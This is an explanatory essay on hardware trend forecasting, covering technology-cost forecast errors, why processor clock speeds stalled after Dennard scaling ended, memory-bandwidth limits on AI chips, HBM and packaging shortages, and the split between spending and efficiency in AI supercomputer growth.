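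For a forecast four years ahead, the error is s × √(4 + 16/30), or about 2.1s, with 30 past changes, and s × √(4 + 16/3), or about 3.1s, with three. The 4 comes from new shocks, and the fraction comes from error in the estimated drift. With only three changes, the drift error contributes more than the new shocks, because one unusual year can change the estimate a great deal. Even 3.1s is too low, since three changes are also too few to estimate s reliably, and the paper's full formula works only for m greater than three.

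Farmer and Lafond estimate that transistor costs fell by an average of about 39% a year, with an s of 0.24. A four-year forecast based on 30 past changes puts the cost at about 14% of its starting level, with a typical error of a factor of 1.7 either way, which gives a range of 8% to 23%. With three past changes, the factor rises to at least 2.1 and the range widens to between 6% and 28%. DRAM prices were noisier, with an s of 0.38, and the typical error is a factor of 2.2 with 30 past changes and 3.2 with three.

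Technologies that improve quickly tend to have larger shocks. Across the sample, s rose by about three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. At that rate, a technology improving as fast as transistors would have an s of about 0.40. The actual s for transistors was lower, so they were unusually steady. It would be risky to apply the error bars of Moore's law to another fast-moving trend such as AI compute, where the data series are also often short.

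The simple formula is also too optimistic because it assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, whereas good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead and found that the average squared error was about twice what the formula predicted. They corrected for this by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year, and a carry-over of 0.63 fitted the errors well. That value raises the error of a four-year forecast based on 30 past changes from 2.1s to about 2.8s. The carry-over estimated directly from the data was lower, about 0.25 on average and 0.19 for transistors, so the size of the correction for any one technology is uncertain.

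With either value, forecast errors fell as Farmer and Lafond raised m, the length of the history used for each forecast, from 4 to 16. This is roughly what one would expect if the underlying rates of progress were fairly stable.

### What the tests can't show

The sample favours trends that continued. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full history, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the middle of a trend doesn't know which technologies will later fail that test. Even among the remaining 53, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slower than forecast, though there were fewer data at that range. Most of the 53 were chemicals, and only a few were computer hardware.

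Neither the formula nor the hindcasts include any information about physics. The error grows smoothly with time, and the method treats a transistor a few atoms wide the same as one a thousand atoms wide. Because the data include some trends that changed abruptly, the method allows for breaks as common as those in the past, but it can't show when a particular technology is about to have one. For that, a forecaster needs engineers who know the obstacles, though they have often predicted breaks too early.

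The tests are also about the unit cost of a product, and that unit can stop being what buyers care about. Farmer and Lafond mention televisions, which improved so much that the price of a set is a poor measure of progress. Similarly, a forecaster in 2004 could have correctly extended the growth in transistor numbers for more than a decade and still badly misjudged how fast a single processor would run.

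## Why did clock speeds stop rising when forecasts said they would not?

In 2002 Intel's chief technology officer forecast 30 GHz processors for 2010. In November 2004 the company began selling a 3.8 GHz desktop processor. It did not sell a 4.0 GHz one until 2014, according to Semiconductor Engineering (2014). Heat stopped the rise, and Intel's own engineers had published calculations of the problem years earlier.

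A processor's clock is a regular electrical pulse that keeps its circuits in step. Its frequency is the number of pulses per second, so a 4 GHz processor runs four billion cycles a second and does a small piece of work in each. Rising frequency was the most convenient kind of progress for users, because old programs ran faster without changes.

### What shrinking does to power

When a transistor switches, it charges or discharges the wires and transistors connected to it. Charging and discharging them once turns C × V² of energy into heat, where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the circuit takes up per volt. At f cycles a second, the power is

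P = C × V² × f

Only part of a chip switches in any one cycle, so C covers just that part.

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) showed how to shrink a transistor without changing how it behaves. Engineers divide the voltages and every dimension, including the thickness of the insulating layer, by the same factor, and multiply the concentration of impurities in the silicon by that factor. The team built transistors a fifth of the usual size, and the currents they measured closely matched the prediction.

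Suppose a new node shrinks every dimension to the usual 0.7 of its old size. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it falls to 0.49 ÷ 0.7 = 0.7 of its old value. Transistors switch in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1 ÷ 0.7 = about 1.43 times as fast.

| After one shrink | Voltage also falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance (C) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
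| Voltage squared (V²) | 0.49 | 1 |
| Frequency (f) | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | about 2 |

When transistors shrink by 30% in each dimension and their voltage falls in proportion, a chip of a given size holds twice as many, runs them 43% faster and gives off no more heat. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. Without the voltage drop, the same gains in density and speed double the heat from each square centimetre.

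Chipmakers never followed Dennard's scaling rules exactly. *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999) found that Intel kept voltage constant down to the 800 nm generation, while power climbed steeply. After that, voltage fell over the long run by only about 15% a generation instead of 30%, according to the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005), and frequency doubled instead of rising by 43%. Those numbers multiply power per unit of area by 0.7 × 0.85² × 2 ÷ 0.49, or about 2.1, each generation. So chips were getting much hotter even in the years when Dennard scaling supposedly worked.

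The extra frequency came from pipelining, which divides the work into shorter steps, as on an assembly line. Cycle length can be measured in gate delays, the time a simple circuit takes to switch. A clock cycle lasted about 32 gate delays at 180 nm and 24 to 26 at 130 nm. The ITRS engineers thought a usable clock pulse needed at least six to eight.

### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its control voltage passes a threshold. It switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that threshold, so engineers who lower one have to lower the other. But a transistor below its threshold isn't completely off. A small current still leaks through it, and this current grows exponentially as the threshold falls:

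leakage current ∝ 10^(−threshold ÷ s)

Here s is the change in voltage that changes the current tenfold. It depends on temperature and doesn't improve when the transistor shrinks. Borkar used an s of 100 millivolts for a chip at 100°C and a starting threshold of 450 millivolts. Lowering that threshold by 15%, or about 68 millivolts, multiplies the leakage by 10^0.68, or almost five.

He also expected each generation of chips to have more transistors, and estimated that a chip's total leakage power would rise about fivefold per generation. Switching power would stay constant under Dennard scaling. If leakage began at 1% of switching power, it would exceed switching power after three generations, since 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

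Dennard and colleagues had seen this in 1974, when they wrote that "subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". They noted that cooling the chip would help but would upset the other scaling rules. They worried mainly about memory chips, where leakage drains away stored bits. Commercial transistors then had thresholds of about two volts, at which leakage was tiny, so the industry could keep shrinking them for decades before leakage mattered for processors.

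The supply voltage of fast processors had nearly stopped falling by the mid-2000s. It fell from 1.8 volts in 2000 to 1.1 in 2005, but only to 1.0 in 2010, according to roadmap figures in Kogge's university lecture *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design* (2011, with later updates). Forecasts of the voltage kept changing. In 2007 the roadmap's engineers expected it to drop below 1 volt in 2011. Their next update pushed this back to 2020, EE Journal (2009) reported, but the 2013 projections gave 0.8 volts for 2015.

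### What the forecasters expected

Pat Gelsinger, who later became Intel's chief executive, made the best-known forecasts. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), he predicted that a 2010 processor would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and do a trillion operations a second. In March 2002 he told a trade show that the typical desktop computer in 2010 would run at 30 GHz and handhelds at 5 GHz (Route Fifty, *Intel exec*, 2002). A month later, according to a later account in Semiconductor Engineering, he forecast 30 GHz, ten billion transistors and a trillion instructions a second.

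These numbers are close to what a simple trend line gives. Intel's processor list has the Pentium III starting at 600 MHz in 1999. Doubling that every two years gives about 27 GHz in 2010.

| Forecast | Year forecast | Forecast clock | Chips on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | over 0.25 GHz | 0.6 GHz in 1999 |
| Gelsinger, 2001 | 2010 | 20–30 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| Gelsinger, 2002 | 2010 | 30 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
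| ITRS, 2006 | 2012 | about 20 GHz | about 4 GHz |
| ITRS, 2007 | 2012 | 6.8 GHz | about 4 GHz |
| ITRS, 2007 | 2022 | 14.3 GHz | under 6 GHz |
| ITRS, 2013 | 2024 | 6.2 GHz | about 6 GHz, in short bursts |

The last column is for desktop processors. Some of IBM's server chips ran at about 5 GHz by 2014, but no chip came near 20 GHz. AI chips have even lower clock speeds, with Nvidia's H100 running below 2 GHz.

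The 2006 roadmap figure comes from a report reproduced in Gropp's *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling*, another set of lecture slides. It assumed growth of almost 18% a year. At that rate, reaching 20 GHz in 2012 would have required a clock speed above 7 GHz in 2006, nearly twice that of the chips Intel was selling. So the figure can't have been an ordinary product forecast.

A footnote in the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) explains the forecast. The engineers had assumed that clock speeds would rise as fast as transistor switching speeds, about 17% a year. In 2007 they cut the assumed growth to about 8% a year to keep a chip's power under about 200 watts. From 2012 they assumed only 4.3%. The report in Gropp's slides concludes that the older projections were roughly right about what transistors could do, but that real processors' frequencies fell short by about a factor of ten because of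 design limits, chiefly power.

### The warnings came first

Two years before Gelsinger's first forecast, Borkar, who ran Intel's circuit research laboratory, extended the trends in frequency, voltage, capacitance and chip size to 2010. A leading processor used about 100 watts in 1999. He calculated that one would use about 2,000 watts in 2010 if the voltage kept falling, and perhaps 10,000 if it didn't. Intel's chips already gave off more heat per square centimetre than a kitchen hot plate. In 1999 his colleague Fred Pollack also showed a chart comparing the power density of processors with that of a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun.

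Gelsinger cited both men in 2001. He wrote that power would become a limiting factor and that "business as usual" would not work, but he ended the same paper with the forecast of 20 to 30 GHz. Kapoor (2011) quotes him as saying that such chips would produce as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor "if nothing changes".

He evidently expected something to change, because his paper proposed putting several processors on one chip, adding special-purpose circuits and enlarging the on-chip memory, which uses about a tenth as much power as logic. Most of these ideas let a chip do more work per cycle, which would have made 30 GHz unnecessary. For example, a 4 GHz chip that does 250 operations per cycle does a trillion per second.

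Intel also hoped to reduce the leakage itself. Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* (2003) describes "sleep transistors", which were meant to cut leakage by a factor of ten to a hundred. This hope was not unreasonable, since engineers had often got past supposed limits to shrinking. Similarly, in 2005 the roadmap's engineers warned that processors designed in the existing way would exceed the power limits of their packages almost fourfold by 2020, but still projected rapid growth in frequency.

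### Tejas and the move to several cores

In May 2004 Intel dropped Tejas, the planned successor to its newest Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a related server chip (Semiconductor Digest). It moved its engineers to dual-core chips, which have two complete processors on one die, and brought those chips forward by 12 to 18 months (R&D World, *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*).

Accounts differ on why Intel cancelled its Tejas chip. *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (New York Times, 2004) reported that Intel had acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall" at 90 nm. According to other reports, Tejas used even more power than the chip it was meant to replace. But an Intel spokesman told IT World Canada that neither engineering nor manufacturing trouble had caused the cancellation, and that dual-core chips simply made more business sense. Both accounts may be true, since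 a chip can be ready for production and still be a worse product than two slower cores using the same power.

The power formula shows why two cores can be better. Replace one core with two that each run at half the frequency and half the voltage. The total power is

2 × C × (V ÷ 2)² × (f ÷ 2) = C × V² × f ÷ 4

If the work divides evenly between the two cores, they can do it at half the voltage with a quarter of the single core's power. In practice, the threshold problem keeps engineers from lowering the voltage that far. If they can lower it by only 20%, the pair uses 64% as much power as the single core.

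Two cores also make better use of silicon. Pollack had observed that, on the same manufacturing process, a new processor design took about twice the area of the old one and ran only about 1.4 times as fast. Two copies of the old design in the same area can do nearly twice the work. This suits a server handling thousands of separate transactions, but a program that must run its steps in order gains almost nothing from the second core.

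### Frequency stopped, transistors did not

Semiconductor Engineering compared the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 of 2004 with Intel's 4.0 GHz chip of 2014. The Pentium 4 had one core, about 125 million transistors and a power rating of 115 watts. The 2014 chip had four cores, about 1.4 billion transistors and a rating of 88 watts. In ten years the frequency rose by 5% and the number of transistors rose about elevenfold, although some of those transistors went to a built-in graphics processor.

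Gelsinger's other forecasts were more accurate than his clock speeds. The billion transistors he forecast in 2001 was close to the 1.16 billion that Intel lists for its 2010 chip, though his 2002 forecast of ten billion was about nine times too high. Desktop processors did not reach a trillion operations a second by 2010, but graphics chips did, on simple arithmetic done in parallel. The H100 does far more in parallel. It runs at under 2 GHz, so it has to do at least 500,000 operations per cycle to reach 10^15 FLOP/s.

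The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have kept growing for decades without Dennard scaling, because the chips would have melted. That is a fair account of the period before 2004, but transistor counts have since grown without full voltage scaling because designers held clock speeds steady and left more of the chip idle at any moment.

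The loss of voltage scaling still slows the growth of computing power. Under Dennard scaling, each shrink reduces the energy for one switch to 34% of its previous value (0.7 × 0.49). At a fixed voltage, it falls only to 70%. For the same power, each shrink therefore allows 2.9 times as many operations under Dennard scaling but only 1.4 times as many at a fixed voltage. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) warned that chips with many cores would also reach a power limit within a few years.

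### Could a forecaster in 2000 have known?

A forecaster in 2000 who looked only at past clock speeds would have had little reason to expect them to stop rising. Intel's 1989 forecast had been far too low. Frequency had levelled off in the mid-1980s and picked up again after the industry changed to a different type of circuit, so it was reasonable to think that a new technology would end another stall.

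Borkar's article was better evidence because he considered several trends together. Frequency, chip size and transistor count could not all keep rising at their old rates until 2010 unless buyers would accept desktop processors that used thousands of watts. Predictions about the end of lithography had relied on guesses about what engineers would fail to invent. Borkar relied much less on such guesses, because heat was already rising in the chips Intel was selling.

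But his calculation didn't show which trend would end, and he proposed limiting the size of chips. He estimated that power would stay near 100 watts with a die about 15 millimetres across. Clock speeds might then have kept rising for years.

There were some reasons to pick frequency as the trend that would stall. Part of its growth came from shortening the steps in the pipeline, which by 2000 could continue for perhaps three or four more generations. Frequency was also the easiest thing to give up, at least for work that could be done in parallel, because several slower cores could make up for it. A careful forecaster could have called 30 GHz unlikely on this evidence. But predicting that clock speeds would stall near 4 GHz in 2004, and not near 10 GHz several years later, would have required knowing how well Intel's attempts to control leakage would work, which Intel didn't know either.

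## Does memory hold back AI chips, as was forecast in 1995?

Memory does hold back AI chips, mainly when a trained model is writing text, because of how much data it can deliver each second. The 1995 forecast was about how long each memory request takes. William Wulf and Sally McKee, two computer scientists at the University of Virginia, warned that processors would soon spend most of their time waiting for memory, and they expected this "memory wall" within a decade. Most ordinary programs never hit it in the way they described.

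### The 1995 argument

A processor can use data much faster than DRAM can supply it, so designers add a cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of data the processor is likely to need again. The average time for a memory request is then

average access time = p × cache time + (1 − p) × memory time

where p is the share of requests that the cache can serve. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, measured time in processor cycles and assumed that a request to the cache always takes one cycle. They also assumed a perfect cache, which misses only when a program asks for something for the first time. They put these unavoidable misses at 1% of requests and the memory time at four cycles.

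Processors were getting about 80% faster each year and DRAM about 7% faster, so memory access time, measured in processor cycles, was growing about 68% a year (1.80 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 1.68).

| Year | Memory time (cycles) | 1% of memory time | Average access time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 54 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2005 | 726 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| 2010 | about 9,800 | 98 | 99 |

The cache contributes at most one cycle to the average access time. Memory's contribution keeps growing, however small the miss rate, and by 2005 it makes up almost all of the average.

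In most programs at least one instruction in five uses memory, so a processor that completes one instruction per cycle makes a memory request about every five cycles. If the average request takes longer than that, the processor has to wait, and a faster processor wouldn't finish the program any sooner. Wulf and McKee called this point the memory wall. They calculated that processors would reach it around 2004, or two or three years later with a cache miss rate of only 0.2%.

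"Hitting the Memory Wall" (1995) described its own forecast as "probably wrong too", noting that every earlier forecast of an end to faster computers had failed because of some unstated assumption.

### How ordinary programs mostly escaped

In *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, Anton Ertl argues that the weak assumption was the fixed miss rate. A program makes only one first request for each piece of data, however long it runs. A program that uses 500 megabytes on a computer whose memory delivers 2 gigabytes a second loses about a quarter of a second to first requests, whether it runs for a minute or a day. Designers had also been making caches fetch more data at a time, from 16 bytes on Intel's 486 to 128 bytes on the Pentium 4, which reduces misses. Ertl accepts that the gap between processor and memory speeds was widening and that some programs would suffer from it.

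HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* (2008) credits better caches, which grew from kilobytes to megabytes and gained extra levels. That can't refute Wulf and McKee's argument, which already assumed a perfect cache. But they thought a miss rate of 2% to 10% was more realistic for the caches of the time, so designers could still gain a good deal before reaching 1%.

Prefetching helped too. The processor predicts what data a program will need and requests it early, so it has often arrived before the program needs it. This works only if the memory has capacity to spare, and Wulf and McKee had assumed that it had none. *Approaches to Addressing the Memory Wall* (Machanick, 2002) reviewed another remedy, giving the processor other work while it waits. Graphics chips rely on this heavily, keeping thousands of small tasks in progress and switching to whichever has its data.

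The forecast also assumed that processors would keep getting 80% faster every year, which would have made them almost 7,000 times as fast after 15 years. Clock speeds stalled in 2004, so the gap between a single core and its memory then grew much more slowly. The memory forecast therefore failed partly because the clock-speed forecasts did. But HPCwire pointed out that the gap kept widening for the chip as a whole, because designers were adding cores.

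In 2004, McKee asked in *Reflections on the memory wall* whether computers were hitting the wall and, if so, for which types of application. AI turned out to be one of them.

### Latency and bandwidth

Latency is the delay between asking for data and receiving the first of it, and bandwidth is the amount of data that arrives each second. In *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing*, Patterson (2004) compared four technologies over 20 to 25 years and found that bandwidth had improved by a factor of 120 to 2,200, while latency had improved by a factor of only 4 to 20.

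The memory time in Wulf and McKee's formula is mostly latency. Engineers can hide latency if they know in advance which data the processor will need, and with AI models they usually do. A model consists largely of weights, the numbers set during training, and the chip reads them in a predictable order. It can request each set of weights while still working on the previous one.

Requesting data earlier doesn't make up for a shortage of bandwidth, because no more data arrives each second. The computer scientist John Ousterhout warned in 1990 that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processors and might limit some classes of application. His warning describes AI chips better than the 1995 forecast does.

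### Has the gap kept growing?

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured the growth of server hardware over 20 years. Every two years, peak FLOP/s grew by a factor of 3, DRAM bandwidth by 1.6 and bandwidth between chips by 1.4. Over the whole period, those rates multiplied peak FLOP/s by about 60,000, memory bandwidth by 100 and bandwidth between chips by 30. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a smaller gap in AI hardware, with compute doubling every 2.3 years (about 1.8 times every two years) and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years (about 1.4 times every two years).

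Nvidia's published specifications allow a rough check on more recent chips. The last column shows peak operations divided by bandwidth, which is the number of operations a chip must do on each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy.

| Chip | Year | Number format | Operations per second | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 16-bit | 0.31 × 10^15 | 2.0 | 150 |
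| H100 | 2022 | 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | 3.35 | 300 |
| B200 | 2024 | 16-bit | 2.5 × 10^15 | 8 | 310 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4-bit | 10 × 10^15 | 8 | 1,250 |
| B300 | 2025 | 4-bit | 15 × 10^15 | 8 | 1,900 |
| Rubin (HBM4) | 2026 | 4-bit | 35 × 10^15 | 22 | 1,600 |

The gap doubled between the A100 and the H100, hardly changed with the B200 and grew by half with the B300. Rubin narrowed it slightly if 35 × 10^15 operations per second is the right figure. Nvidia also advertises 50 × 10^15 for running models, which relies on a compression feature. By that figure, the gap grew again, to about 2,300 operations per byte.

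Memory bandwidth per chip grew 6.6-fold in the four years from Nvidia's H100 to Rubin, or about 2.6-fold every two years, well above the long-run rate of 1.6-fold. The links between Nvidia's chips also sped up, from 900 to 3,600 gigabytes a second, doubling every two years.

A chip's memory bandwidth is the number of HBM stacks multiplied by the width of each stack's connection and the speed of each wire. From the H100 to Rubin, Nvidia went from five stacks to eight, HBM4 doubled each stack's connection from 1,024 to 2,048 wires, and each wire became about twice as fast. Only the wire speed is likely to keep improving with every generation, because more stacks need a larger package and designers can't double the number of wires very often. Wulf and McKee made the same complaint about the remedies they knew of, calling them one-time boosts.

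### What bandwidth does to a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it has to use all its weights to produce each one. The chip can't keep all the weights next to its arithmetic units, so it reads them from HBM again for every token.

An H100 running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights has to read all 70 gigabytes of them for each token it writes for one user. It reads 3,350 gigabytes a second from memory, so it can write that user at most about 3,350 ÷ 70 = 48 tokens a second. Each token also takes 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. The chip can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for about 14,000 tokens a second, nearly 300 times as many as its memory allows.

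Computer engineers describe this with the "roofline" formula:

achievable speed = min(peak speed, bandwidth × operations per byte)

The 70-billion-weight model does two operations for each byte read from memory, but an H100 has to do about 590 per byte to reach its peak speed at 8-bit precision. The chip therefore runs the model at about a third of 1% of that speed.

Gholami and colleagues measured this effect on an Intel server processor with two older models, BERT-Base and GPT-2, which are nearly the same size and do nearly the same amount of arithmetic. GPT-2 took much longer because it writes one token at a time and so fetches far more data for each operation than BERT, which reads a whole text at once. They served one user at a time, which is the worst case, and they note that large batches mostly remove the problem.

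Reading a user's prompt takes less memory bandwidth because the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, using each weight thousands of times after fetching it once. Training also processes whole texts at once, so arithmetic speed and the links between chips usually matter more than memory bandwidth.

### Batching

A company serving a model normally processes requests from many users together in a batch. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce one token for each user. With ten users, it gets almost ten times as many tokens from each reading.

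Users can't share the key-value cache, though. It holds intermediate results from all the earlier tokens in a conversation, and the chip reads it again for every new token. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), the cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes for about 4,000 tokens in Llama 3 70B, a model of the size used above, if each number takes up two bytes. At 128,000 tokens it takes up 43 gigabytes, and in a model designed like the older GPT-3 it would take up 618 gigabytes, more than the model's weights.

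An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. The model's weights take up 70, which leaves room for seven conversations of 4,000 tokens. To generate one token for each conversation, the chip reads about 79 gigabytes. It can do this 42 times a second, so it produces about 295 tokens a second in total, six times as many as for a single user.

Spreading the model over eight H100s helps far more, because the chips need only one copy of the weights between them. They have room for about 425 conversations and can produce about 2,200 tokens a second per chip, if they lose no time exchanging data. That is 46 times the output when serving a single user, but only about 16% of what the arithmetic units could do. Adding more users wouldn't close the gap, because each new token requires reading a 1.3-gigabyte cache, so memory bandwidth limits each chip to about 2,500 tokens a second however large the batch.

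Model designers have responded by shrinking the cache. Llama 3 shares parts of it between different parts of the model, and Patel and Singh report that a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek makes the cache roughly ten times smaller than in the original design.

### Sparse models

Many recent models are sparse, meaning they contain many groups of weights, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights that uses about 3% of them for each token.

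For a single user, sparsity saves both arithmetic and bandwidth, because the chip reads only the selected experts. In a large batch, different users' tokens need different experts, so the chip reads nearly all the weights but still does only about 3% of the arithmetic. A sparse model therefore needs a much larger batch to keep the arithmetic units busy.

Epoch AI assumes that a rack of 72 B200-class chips serves B users, each of whom sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The rack can process new users' prompts while it waits for data for the others, so the total time is whichever is longer, arithmetic or data transfer:

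time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

Reading the weights 1,000 times takes 869 milliseconds. With ten users, data transfer takes 874 milliseconds and arithmetic only 15. The two times are equal at about 870 users, and with more users arithmetic is the limit.

Real systems don't achieve these ideal speeds. Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth. Putting those figures into the formula raises the crossover from about 870 users to about 4,500. The 30% also reflects delays from sending data between chips, so memory isn't responsible for all of this change.

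Providers can move the crossover back down. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses at once, so the chip reads the weights fewer times. Epoch AI estimates that this makes writing about three times as fast and raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes another approach, Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, which uses separate chips for reading prompts and for writing.

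In Epoch AI's calculation, longer prompts make arithmetic the limit at fewer users, about 130 for prompts of 25,000 tokens. AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, probably behave differently. Most of the text they send is the same from one step to the next, so the provider can keep the cache and skip much of the arithmetic. SemiAnalysis reports that these long conversations strain HBM capacity, so providers have to move some of the cache to ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives. For agents, the amount of memory can matter as well as its speed.

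### Packaging, then memory, ran short

Production of AI chips also depends on memory. According to Epoch AI, the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its 3 nm to 5 nm logic chip production. Epoch AI concludes that HBM and packaging were the main limits on AI chip production. The designers could have gotten more logic chips by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but for HBM they would mostly have been bidding against one another.

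The 90% figure is weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems. Manufacturers make HBM and CoWoS packages almost entirely for AI chips, so AI companies would use most of the supply even without a shortage. The four designers' share of HBM also rose partly because American export controls had removed Chinese buyers. Reports from suppliers and customers are better evidence of a shortage.

Packaging ran short first. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes TSMC's CoWoS capacity as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, and expects it to reach 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026. The figures come from industry analysts because TSMC doesn't publish them.

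HBM became the tighter limit during 2025. By May 2026 SK hynix, Samsung and Micron had effectively sold all they could make, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the EUV scanners to equip them. Epoch AI says prices spiked in early 2026. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage will last until at least the end of 2027.

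Memory has also become a larger part of what a chip costs to make. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed at about 13% or 14%. Allowing for uncertainty in memory costs alone, the ranges are 48–56% and 60–67%, which don't overlap. They do overlap if the estimates for all the other costs were also wrong, in the opposite direction to memory, but such errors are unlikely to have reversed direction between 2024 and 2025.

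Part of the reason is that chips now carry more memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and its B300 has 288. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the roughly $30 billion increase in spending on components between 2024 and 2025. Extra memory raises a chip's price without raising its FLOP/s, so measures of peak performance per dollar don't capture what the memory adds.

### Inference capacity and raw compute

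Buyers have in effect been paying to reduce the memory limit. The total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped since 2022 is about 70 million terabytes a second. Epoch AI estimates that it grew by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, while total compute grew by a factor of about 3.4. These totals depend on estimates of how many chips of each type companies sold, but they suggest that the world's AI hardware as a whole has been gaining bandwidth faster than arithmetic speed, the opposite of the long-run trend for server hardware.

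In May 2026 Epoch AI expected inference capacity, the capacity to run models, to grow at about the same rate as compute, 3.4 times a year. It reasoned that whichever grows more slowly, compute or bandwidth, must eventually limit inference growth. In November it published a different kind of estimate, based on an index that, as *Our latest work* explains, includes memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. On that measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times (Epoch AI).

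If arithmetic had been the only limit, the capacity to run agents would have grown at the same rate as FLOP/s. A forecast based on FLOP/s alone would have been too low by a factor of about 1.8 after one year. But the estimate covers only one year and one kind of work. The extra growth also can't continue indefinitely, because once chips have enough memory and fast enough links to keep their arithmetic units busy, adding more of either won't help much.

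## Do the largest computers grow through better chips or bigger budgets?

The largest AI computers have grown mainly through bigger budgets. Between 2019 and 2025, higher hardware spending accounted for about 70% of the growth in their peak speed, and more speed per dollar accounted for the rest. The proportions change from year to year. In 2025, when Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100, more speed per dollar contributed more than higher spending to the growth in total compute sold.

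### Separating money from chips

A computer's performance is the money its owner spent on it multiplied by the performance each dollar bought:

performance = spending × performance per dollar

The growth rates of the two factors multiply as well. If budgets double every year and a dollar buys 30% more performance every year, the largest machine gets 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 times as fast each year.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers. They define these as systems on a single campus that could train large models and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine when they started up. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5 times a year between 2019 and early 2025, and their hardware cost grew 1.9 times a year after inflation. Performance per dollar therefore grew 2.5 ÷ 1.9, or about 1.3 times a year.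 Growth rates that multiply can be compared through their logarithms, so the share that came from spending is

ln 1.9 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.64 ÷ 0.92 = about 70%

The same study also found that the number of chips in the leading machines and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6 times a year. Better chips contributed less than these equal rates suggest, because the hardware cost per chip also grew, by 1.9 ÷ 1.6, or about 1.2 times a year, so buyers paid for part of the improvement in each chip. Dividing 1.6 by 1.2 gives the same 1.3-fold annual growth in performance per dollar as before. Epoch AI compares two Nvidia chips over a longer period. The GB300, on sale in 2025, has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much, so performance per dollar rose only about 37-fold.

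The split by number of chips helps estimate how many processors and memory stacks factories have to supply, but judging how long buyers can afford the growth requires the split by money.

### How reliable is the 70%?

Pilz and colleagues searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" in consecutive 12-day windows from 2019 onwards. A language model picked out names and chip counts from the results, and the researchers checked the candidates by hand. They also used company announcements and existing lists. The growth rates come from only the 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

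The dataset covers an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about 43% of Meta's chips, less than 4% of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's. These gaps distort the measured growth rate if companies became more or less open over time. For example, if companies kept more of their largest machines secret in 2020 than in 2025, the measured rate is too high.

The cost figures are less reliable than the performance figures. Few companies publish what they paid, so the researchers usually multiplied the price of the chips by 1.64 for the rest of the server, by 1.23 for the network and by 0.85 for a bulk discount. They expect the result to be within a factor of three of the true cost for 90% of machines.

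Errors in the cost estimates affect the growth rate only if their relative size changes over the years. If the 2019 estimates were double the true cost and the 2025 estimates were correct, cost grew by a factor of 2.1 a year, and spending accounted for about 83% of the growth in performance. If the 2019 estimates were correct and the 2025 estimates were double the true cost, spending accounted for about 57%, still more than half.

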